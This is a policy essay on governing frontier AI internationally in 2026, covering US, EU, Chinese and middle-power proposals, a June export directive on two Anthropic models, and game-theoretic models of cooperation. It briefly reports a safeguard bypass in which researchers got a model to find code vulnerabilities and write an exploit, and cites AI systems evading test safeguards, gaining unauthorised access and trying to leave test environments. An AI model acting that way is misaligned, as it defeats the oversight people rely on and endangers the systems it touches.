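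In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described the international efforts he opposed as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. In his view, policy that concentrates on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that centralising control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. For the United States, he preferred to update existing rules sector by sector.

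Other officials have left some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing joint work with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not yet decided how to proceed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity later that month, which asks governments to approach AI through opportunity instead of restriction. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) records that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation", but also that governments must manage AI's "bad elements" very carefully.

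Most of these objections apply more to a world regulator than to the IAIO, which would leave legislation to each state and put no inspectors inside companies. Two still apply to the IAIO. Foreign auditors would judge whether American law was good enough. If they found it inadequate, American companies would lose customers, which would put pressure on Congress. And if China held a permanent seat in the core group, as Trager now suggests, Chinese officials would help write the standards. The administration's objection to Chinese influence on standards is therefore harder to answer than its objection to global control.

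### Ball's argument against international and central regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most developed version of the case. Dean Ball wrote it as a fellow at several American think tanks, and soon afterwards joined the White House, where he helped draft the Action Plan. He agrees that frontier developers pose unusual risks and that AI may one day be capable enough to require some global arrangement. But he sees no path to one now, because the United States and China are in a long struggle, partly over technical standards.

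Ball also raises a difficulty that better relations between countries would not remove. He holds that each country has the right to decide how it uses a general-purpose technology, within very wide limits set only by catastrophic harm. He suspects that policing even those limits would require someone to watch every use of AI in the world. This is a serious objection to a body that regulates uses, but a weaker one to a body that mainly monitors large training runs and data centres, and Ball himself observes that governments can see computing hardware much more easily than software.

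Ball's case against a central domestic regulator draws on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. Regulated companies may capture their regulator, but Ball worries more about other groups whose income AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. If one office controlled every frontier model, each of these groups would lobby it to slow the technology down, for example by demanding that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with licensed work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

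He also has practical doubts. A regulator of AI would need to use AI well, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Companies may be unwilling to share secrets with an official who could use the information against them. Congress also underfunds even agencies whose work both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was still using outdated computer systems.

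Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers. Developers who choose to join would gain protection from some lawsuits. The bodies would compete, so that better methods could emerge. To stop developers from simply choosing the most lenient body, the government could revoke a body's licence after a serious failure, and every company that body had certified would immediately lose its protection.

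This safeguard needs a government above the competing regulators. There is no government above countries, and the nearest substitute would be the IAIO's power to withdraw a state's certificate. Ball proposes building working practices at home first, in a form other countries could copy, and waiting for "narrow windows of opportunity" for cooperation. He expects private bodies to operate across borders more easily than governments do.

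### How one country's law reaches others

A government can influence foreign companies without a treaty if it controls something they want, usually access to customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act also covers AI systems run from abroad if people in the EU use their output. A company can therefore avoid these duties only by giving up the European market. If a provider breaches the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

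The United Kingdom considered something similar while planning a frontier AI bill. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. They advised against pressing British power too far abroad. Under their proposal, the regulator would normally accept credible assurances from foreign regulators and intervene directly only in emergencies. The group, which includes Trager, treats domestic law as part of international regulation, but adds that no state can build a system of mutual assurances alone.

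A state that produces a scarce good can use export controls to keep it from leaving the country. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 under the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few products. Ball describes how the controls then expanded. Buyers found illicit and half-legal ways to get chips, officials closed the gaps, and within about two years the Biden administration had issued a framework for the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and advanced models. Trump later repealed the framework. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and Ball expects them to become ineffective once China succeeds.

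### Two American designs

In the summer of 2026, the heads of two leading developers proposed national regulators for frontier AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in June alongside a framework from his company. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan in July. The table draws on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

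| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body it resembles | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers with industry money and federal oversight | The Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency |
| Models covered | Those that reach set benchmark scores, from any country, open or closed | Those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
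| Who tests | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work |
| Power over release | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a pass needed to deploy in the US | Government may block or deter a dangerous release, with penalties tied to global revenue |

Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly over who should have the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block models from the day it is set up, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although under Anthropic's own summary policymakers could start with a lighter approach. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they had proved reliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers a US-led international forum that certifies countries as well as companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance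 of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in a separate OpenAI plan could not block a release.

The choice of threshold matters most for foreign models. A developer in China that spent little and earned little would fall outside Anthropic's rules however capable its model was. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that model only after someone tested it, and the South African news site TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to tests. The body could keep an untested model off the American market but could not recall one whose parameters were already online.

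Neither plan has the administration's backing. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Axios reports that officials privately admit they cannot leave frontier AI entirely alone. Critics of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fear that complicated certification would favour those companies, which have the lawyers and engineers to get through it, and burden smaller competitors.

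### Do large markets export their rules?

Hassabis hopes that the American body he proposes would become a starting point for shared international standards. Europe has long had this kind of influence, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that must obey EU rules in Europe often apply them everywhere, because making a second version of the product would cost more than complying (the de facto effect). Foreign legislatures also copy EU laws (the de jure effect), sometimes at the urging of companies that already follow them and want their competitors to do the same.

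In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the draft AI Act were likely to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect especially likely among large US technology companies with systems that the Act calls "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants.

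There has been little time to test that prediction, because the high-risk duties were not due to start until August 2026 and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The rules for general-purpose models offer better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. When a signatory evaluates a model for Europe, the results also apply to the same model elsewhere, and people outside Europe can read the safety frameworks published there. But leading developers had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit, before the EU duties began, so European law is only partly responsible for them. South Korea has followed Europe in regulating AI by level of risk, and its law took effect in January 2026. The US administration has instead pressed the EU to stop adding rules.

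The de facto effect depends on whether a company can cheaply treat Europeans differently. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so European rules about training and testing tend to affect models sold elsewhere too. A company can limit changes to labels, complaints procedures or launch dates to Europe. It can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with one that handled images as well as text. Disclosure and testing rules therefore spread more easily than prohibitions. If the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the European market, its developer could still sell it elsewhere.

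### Harm from countries without rules

Suppose Corvane were based in a country with no AI law and had posted C5's parameters online instead of selling access. American and European regulators could forbid companies to use C5, but the criminal who attacked the hospitals would still download it.

Defenders of national regulation can answer that a country can protect itself wherever an attack comes from. Anthropic's framework includes such measures: hardening the software the internet runs on, replacing old systems in critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic genes, and stockpiling protective equipment. None of these needs a foreign government's permission. The company admits it has much less to offer against AI systems that escape their developers' control. Defenders can add that a state with no rules could also stay outside the IAIO, which could pressure it only through trade.

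A national regulator acting alone could not apply even that much pressure unless it governed a very large market. After the UN meeting of September 2025, Axios raised another drawback of staying out of international arrangements. If an AI disaster happens, the United States may not belong to whatever agreement other countries use to contain it.

### Is there a race to weaken rules?

Trager and colleagues expected governments to relax their rules to help their own companies, and several episodes fit that expectation. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and then postponed it. The European Commission also proposed delaying its rules, after long-running complaints that regulation was making Europe less competitive. Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that EU rules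 were driving American companies away, and that Europe was falling behind in a way that "will not be reversible in years".

Each episode also has a local explanation. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, and the committees writing European standards were late. None of the episodes shows the full sequence of one government loosening a rule and another following to keep up. American pressure on Brussels comes closest, but Washington was urging Brussels to loosen its rules rather than tempting it by example.

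Other evidence points the opposite way. New York and Illinois went further than California. Officials feared cyberattacks, so the federal government tightened its control of frontier models even during a race with China that Trump says the United States must win. Competition seems to weaken or delay rules against dangers that still look remote, and to matter less once a model has alarmed people. Trump told the UN in September that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, a 30-day review would not end that lead.

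### Paying for the same test many times

Separate regulators may each want to run their own tests. If ten countries copied Hassabis's 30-day review and ran their reviews in sequence, a model would wait 300 days. Simultaneous reviews would keep the wait at 30 days but give ten agencies access to an unreleased model, and a thief would have to break into only one of them. Large developers could bear the repetition more easily than small ones.

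To reduce the cost, Caputo and colleagues would let regulators rely on one another, and Ball would have the same private auditor work in several countries. Both ideas keep the law national, but they need some agreement about whose tests to trust. Without one, most countries may get no assurance. Accascina, a former UN development official, writes that only Britain and the United States regularly test leading models before release, and asks why the other 191 states should go without.

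### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 dispute over two Anthropic models shows how much the rest of the world can depend on one government. On 12 June, days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export".

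The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that competitors' less capable models could do the same.

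The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Because the company could not split its service, a rule written for some users applied to all of them, which is also how the Brussels effect arises.

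About two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but foreign customers still had to wait. DW describes the organisations as a small group of cybersecurity firms, while Accascina puts the number at roughly a hundred institutions. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts at 18 days. Customers regained Fable 5 the next day. In return Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively. So for 18 days the United States had a legally binding licence requirement for frontier models, though it covered exports and not release at home.

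On a favourable reading, a national authority saw a possible danger, acted within hours and reversed itself in less than three weeks. But it acted without a published test or any procedure for appeal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington. Anews' *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued at the Security Council in September that no single actor should dominate AI.

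Hassabis's standards body might have prevented the crisis by testing Fable 5 against a published protocol before its launch. But the government could still have imposed export controls, and foreign governments would have had no seat on the body's board. The IAIO might not have helped either, because Trager and colleagues would let an exporting state refuse even a certified buyer for its own reasons.

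A country that wants protection from such an order needs another supplier or a model it can run itself. In a February speech in New Delhi, Kratsios had promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure abroad that the buyers would own, and that open-source models would let them adapt AI to their needs. But Fable 5 ran as a service under Anthropic's control, so its foreign users lost it when the company switched it off and had to fall back on other models, including Anthropic's earlier ones, which the directive did not affect. In the same speech, Kratsios called complete self-sufficiency in AI unrealistic for any country.

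## The case for starting with a group of willing states

Countries that can't be self-sufficient in AI can still act together. A few states could agree common rules for frontier AI, share information more freely with one another than with outsiders, and admit other states once the arrangement works. Economists would call such a group a club if its members receive something that outsiders don't, such as early test results or entry to a shared market. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested that a smaller group could found the IAIO and let others in later.

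Most of the candidates are "middle powers", influential states that rank below the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) argues that they have an opening because the UN seems blocked, the United States has given up its old role of managing cooperation, and few countries want China to take it over. Because middle powers have different interests and values, Carnegie expects a shifting set of small initiatives that states join selectively. It also warns that both superpowers may try to thwart these initiatives.

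### Speed, trust and the states left outside

A small group has fewer objections to settle and can leave out the governments most likely to block an agreement, but it won't necessarily act quickly. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers called the Hiroshima AI Process. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention it. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined the leaders there for a working lunch whose topics included regulation.

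Trust may be the bigger advantage. Suppose three countries test Corvane's model C5, and one finds that the model can break into a widely used hospital records system. That country's regulator would help the other two most by sending them the exact method, so that they could repeat the test and warn their own hospitals. The same document would also be useful to criminals. Three agencies that have inspected one another's security might well exchange it, whereas an organisation with 190 members would probably circulate a summary without the method. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) makes the broader case that middle powers gain more influence from trusted partnerships, in which each contributes a different strength, than from pursuing AI independence that they cannot achieve.

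Starting with a group of willing states makes the rules less legitimate. Founders can write rules that suit their own companies and regulators, and a country that wants to join later must accept those rules or stay out. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was speaking in Shanghai at the launch of a Chinese-led organisation whose 29 founding members make up about 15% of the UN's membership, so even a body with "World" in its name can start with a minority of states.

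Clubs can also become rival blocs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered some fragmentation inevitable because the United States, the EU and China had long taken different approaches to digital rules, which scholars label market-driven, rights-driven and state-driven. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A middle powers club would make the world more dangerous* objects to forming such a club at all. It responds to a speech in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together because the United States had become a danger to the order it built. The article calls the speech "a call to arms" and considers this approach risky.

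So far the blocs overlap. Kazakhstan helped found the Chinese-led organisation in July and signed a Nordic-led appeal for AI controls in September. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the same appeal, and in November they joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains. Governments seem to be keeping their options open, which makes a split into closed camps less likely but also means a signature commits them to little.

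### Three versions from 2026

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that a group of countries admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies meet agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. Their Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible members. Corvane could perhaps ignore one of these countries, but it would find it much harder to give up all of them. It would also need to pass only a single set of tests to enter every member's market.

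LaForge and Orr also want members to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. They hope middle powers will bring a joint agenda, with clear red lines for frontier development, to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Of the three parts of a regime, this plan contains standards and something close to a licence to deploy, but no rule on liability. If an official had to accept the test results before sales could begin, the testing requirement would work as a licence. If a company only had to hold an auditor's report, it would be a condition of sale that someone might check afterwards. The plan would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in-house. Its checks would apply to companies and their models, not to governments as under the IAIO. Members would still have to decide whose tests and auditors to trust.

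OpenAI's version starts with the United States. In May, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In July, Altman wrote that the US-led forum he prefers would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Access to frontier AI would be the benefit of membership, which makes the forum a club in the strict sense.

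OpenAI published its detailed proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. Its main elements are a mechanism for making national and international standards fit together, and common measurements and incident reports. OpenAI wants AI safety institutes and similar technical bodies to do this work through their existing networks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists India, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea among the countries in these networks, but not China.

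The standards could cover how to measure a model's abilities, how to tell whether AI is taking over the research that produces its successors, how humans should supervise that research, and how to grade incidents by severity. Regulators need a shared severity scale before they can combine their records. If one country counts every attempt by a model to leave its test environment and another counts only the attempts that succeed, their totals can't be compared.

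OpenAI said that these standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. The proposal therefore covers standards but leaves licensing to each government, and it does not address liability. These omissions suit OpenAI, which would have to apply for any licence, but they also make the plan easier for the current US administration to accept.

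The weak point is the response to an alarming measurement. In a separate list of commitments, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slowed progress on its own models. But without a licence or some other binding rule, the developer that had just failed the test would decide whether to stop.

China's version already exists. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. Besides China, the founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and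 fair".

WAICO has a more formal foundation than the other two, an agreement between states, but the least regulatory content. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no technical standard, licence or liability rule. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places for developing countries on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* ("Agreement of 29 countries for a new organisation for international cooperation in AI", 2026). A government with no frontier developer may value this training more than a testing protocol. WAICO could write standards later, and its members might then adopt them without having taken part in the American or European work.

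### The leaders' call of September

On the day OpenAI published its plan, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's presidential office, refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.

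They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call does not specify the thresholds or who would approve a model after testing, and it does not mention liability. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the Call is not binding and creates no agency.

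The first 22 signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Call. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. So were India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, which LaForge and Orr hope to see in their coalition. Without those four countries, the coalition's market would be much smaller.

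Britain and France stayed off the list without opposing the idea. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls Britain "noticeably absent", but notes that Burnham promised in his UN speech to lead on a global agreement. The British government also said it would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. By November, President Macron had a rival text to promote, the Paris Call for AI Security.

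UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day it launched and repeated its request that states explore a new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He also welcomed a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI about loss of human control, and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier companies, to work with the panel.

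Two days later, the Security Council discussed AI at a meeting convened by France. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for common testing standards, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and international reporting of serious incidents. France supported an international framework, China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, and the United States opposed a global regulator. By early December, UN members did not appear to have opened talks on the institution. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, had anticipated this problem. His *Statement* (2026) welcomed the leaders' words but added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

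### Two players, and what each fears

The hardest question for any club is whether the United States and China, which build most frontier models, would join. A simple game shows what the answer depends on. Each country either accepts or refuses common limits on its developers. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American result first.

| | China accepts limits | China refuses |
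|---|---|---|
| **United States accepts limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States refuses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China accepts, the United States gets 4 by refusing and 3 by accepting. If China refuses, the United States gets 1 by refusing and 0 by accepting. Refusing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore refuse and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both accepted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and when it is played only once, promises alone don't change the outcome.

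Now suppose each government believes that an unrestrained race could end in disaster even for the winner. Refusing while the other side accepts might then be worth only 2. Each government would do best to accept if its rival accepts, but still to refuse if its rival refuses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual acceptance and mutual refusal can both last, so each government needs confidence that the other will accept. A credible joint announcement, with some means of checking it, could be enough.

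A club of other states can change the first game too. Let *t* be what a country loses in trade and supplies when the club shuts it out for refusing. Refusing is then worth 4 − *t* against a rival that accepts, compared with 3 for accepting, and 1 − *t* against a rival that refuses, compared with 0. In both cases, accepting is better if *t* is greater than 1. But a government might join and cheat in secret. If the club has a probability *p* of catching it, the expected loss is *p* × *t*, which must exceed 1 to deter cheating. The club therefore has to catch more than half of all cheats if *t* is 2, but only more than a quarter if *t* is 4.

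The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies and officials disagree openly about regulation. It is also played only once, whereas real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to a broken promise by withholding cooperation later. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, unless one side expects to win so decisively that there will be no next round. Predictions of recursive self-improvement endanger an agreement partly because they make a short lead look permanent.

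American officials mostly talk about the outcome in which the United States restrains itself alone and gets 0. The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reports that the administration has rejected calls to slow AI development because a pause would give China room to catch up. This is a good reason not to go first, since a country that restrains itself alone does badly in both versions of the game. But it is little evidence of whether Washington would refuse to restrain itself if China were verifiably doing the same.

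### What Washington and Beijing have done

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions that both governments made a statement on AI at the Beijing summit in May. On 24 September Trump received Xi at the White House and said the two countries would hold important discussions on AI. Xi called for closer communication and said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

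On 19 November they met in Shenzhen with President Putin of Russia. The columnist Gideon Rachman judged in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that "nothing of significance was agreed" there. Trump announced joint safeguards that month, but they may still be only an intention, since neither government appears to have published rules that developers would have to obey.

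Chinese statements about losing control of AI have become stronger. In July Xi called for greater awareness of the risks and for AI to remain under human control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they face something closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But China gives up nothing by making these statements, and they serve its diplomacy. In the same July speech Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others. That reads as a complaint about American chip controls, so China's conditions for joining a regime may well include access to chips.

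On 16 October China also proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but would let foreigners use them through websites and apps and would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal shows that Beijing, like Washington, is willing to interrupt AI trade for its own reasons. A state in a regime of conditional market access would need similar legal powers, but would have to use them as the group decided.

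None of this commits either side to binding limits. Trager predicts that both would join if their trading partners did, but nobody has yet applied that pressure, so the record of 2026 can't refute the prediction. The record does show that, without such pressure, leaders' meetings and public warnings have produced very few rules.

### A regime without the two largest powers

If neither the United States nor China joins, the club would contain only a small part of the industry it is meant to regulate, since the two countries hold more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Five American companies expected to spend over $700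 billion on capital projects in 2026. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come near such sums.

A club without the United States or China could still regulate what companies sell to its own people. It could also pool incident reports, train regulators and build testing laboratories that no small state could afford. If either country changed course after an accident, it could join a system of rules already in operation. But the club couldn't stop a dangerous training run in either country, or see what a company does with a model it never sells. These are the cases that Anderljung and colleagues wanted a development licence to cover.

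Some authors want the club to build frontier models as well as regulate them. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls AI bridge powers, pool their computing power, energy, talent and data. The project would start with a small group sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and expand later. It could use existing European arrangements such as free movement of workers and the Horizon Europe research fund.

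Such a partnership would give its members an AI supplier that the US government couldn't cut off and that was fully subject to their own licensing laws. But it would also add another competitor to the AI race, and the member governments might regulate the company leniently because they owned it.

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, disputes the belief that outsiders can steer American AI development at all. Leicht lists the attempts: safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbying of smaller governments to influence larger ones, plans to extract concessions from the United States, and a search for signatories to a treaty. Leicht considers the EU AI Act the main test of this belief, calls the Act "famously unpopular" and thinks it is doing badly.

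The evidence from companies' behaviour is more mixed than Leicht's account. Several leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice while their own government was telling Europe to regulate less. This gives some support to Trager's argument that companies will want customers in the countries that join. But signing a code mostly about documents and risk assessments requires little of a developer. Holding back a finished model for months would be a much greater burden, and a company facing that requirement might ask Washington for help instead of complying. The most likely result of a club without the two powers is that their companies follow its less demanding rules while their governments stay outside.

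### What the middle powers can withhold

LaForge and Orr count on market access as leverage, but a coalition that bars an American model also harms its own hospitals, banks and software companies, unless they have something nearly as good to use instead. When foreigners lost access to Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June, the loss hurt those customers but not the US government. A coalition's threat is most believable where buyers already accept delays and extra cost for the sake of safety. A hospital, for example, can wait six months for a certified model more easily than a programmer can. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate their own AI efforts on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price, and a joint market rule could sensibly begin with those uses.

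Chip-making gives a few of these states more bargaining power. American companies depend on the Dutch, German, South Korean and Japanese suppliers that Trager listed, and replacing any of them would take years. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible bargain of "chips for frontier access", in which allies keep supplying the hardware and the United States keeps giving them access to its best AI. The bargain could also include safety rules.

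This kind of pressure works slowly. If the Netherlands refused to ship a new machine, the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and companies would run short only when they tried to expand. A state could not use the refusal to stop a particular model next month. The refusal would also hurt the supplier, whose factories depend on the same customers.

The bargain may not hold, either. Forethought warns that the United States could stop sharing once it had superintelligence, because it might no longer need its allies. One suggested remedy is "kill switches", which would let those allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Forethought places this at a much later stage, after governments have grasped the strategic stakes. It is hard to imagine any US administration agreeing to it, because it would have to trust its allies not to use the switches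 in an unrelated quarrel and to keep them secure from hackers.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* goes further, proposing a treaty under which middle powers would jointly deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. The treaty is meant as an alternative to the "Vassal's Wager" that middle powers may make without an agreement, in which each allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner of the race will respect its sovereignty. That wager does nothing to reduce the risk that the winner loses control of its own system. But joining the treaty would be a far greater commitment than adopting a common testing rule, and it would bring middle powers into direct confrontation with the countries that protect many of them.

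The same suppliers have less leverage over China, because American export controls already limit what it can buy. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year. At the Shanghai conference in July, Huawei showed a large Chinese-made computing system intended to fill the gap. A club could offer China more by restoring supplies than it could take away by cutting them, but it would need American consent to make that offer, because Washington's controls are the main obstacle.

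The suppliers also belong to different groups. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September Call. Japan and South Korea were not among its first signatories, but on 15 November they joined the United States and seven other countries in a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits members to protect sensitive technologies together. It proposes five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience, but none on testing or licensing models. If Japan or South Korea withheld memory or materials to force safety rules on American developers, it would be acting against a partner with which it had just promised to secure those supplies.

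## The case for a stronger international authority

A club of willing states would have the same weakness as the IAIO, because each government would still police its own companies. Some writers think this is not enough for frontier AI and want an international body that can inspect laboratories and data centres, or an agreement that bans the most dangerous training.

Part of the case for a stronger international authority is that small risks add up over many reviews. As an invented example, if certified regulators review 20 models a year between them, and each review has a 1% chance of passing a model that later causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Inspectors who cut the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 18%. A low error rate therefore doesn't reassure people who think the world might not survive one mistake.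 Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built. Miotti uses the term for autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control.

A government may also protect its own developers. If Corvane were its country's best hope of keeping up with foreign rivals, the regulator would be under pressure to pass C5, and the IAIO would rely heavily on that government's records. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, whereas nuclear inspectors go inside the facilities they inspect.

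### How nuclear inspection works

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it most of its inspection work. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and must let the agency check what they declare about their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

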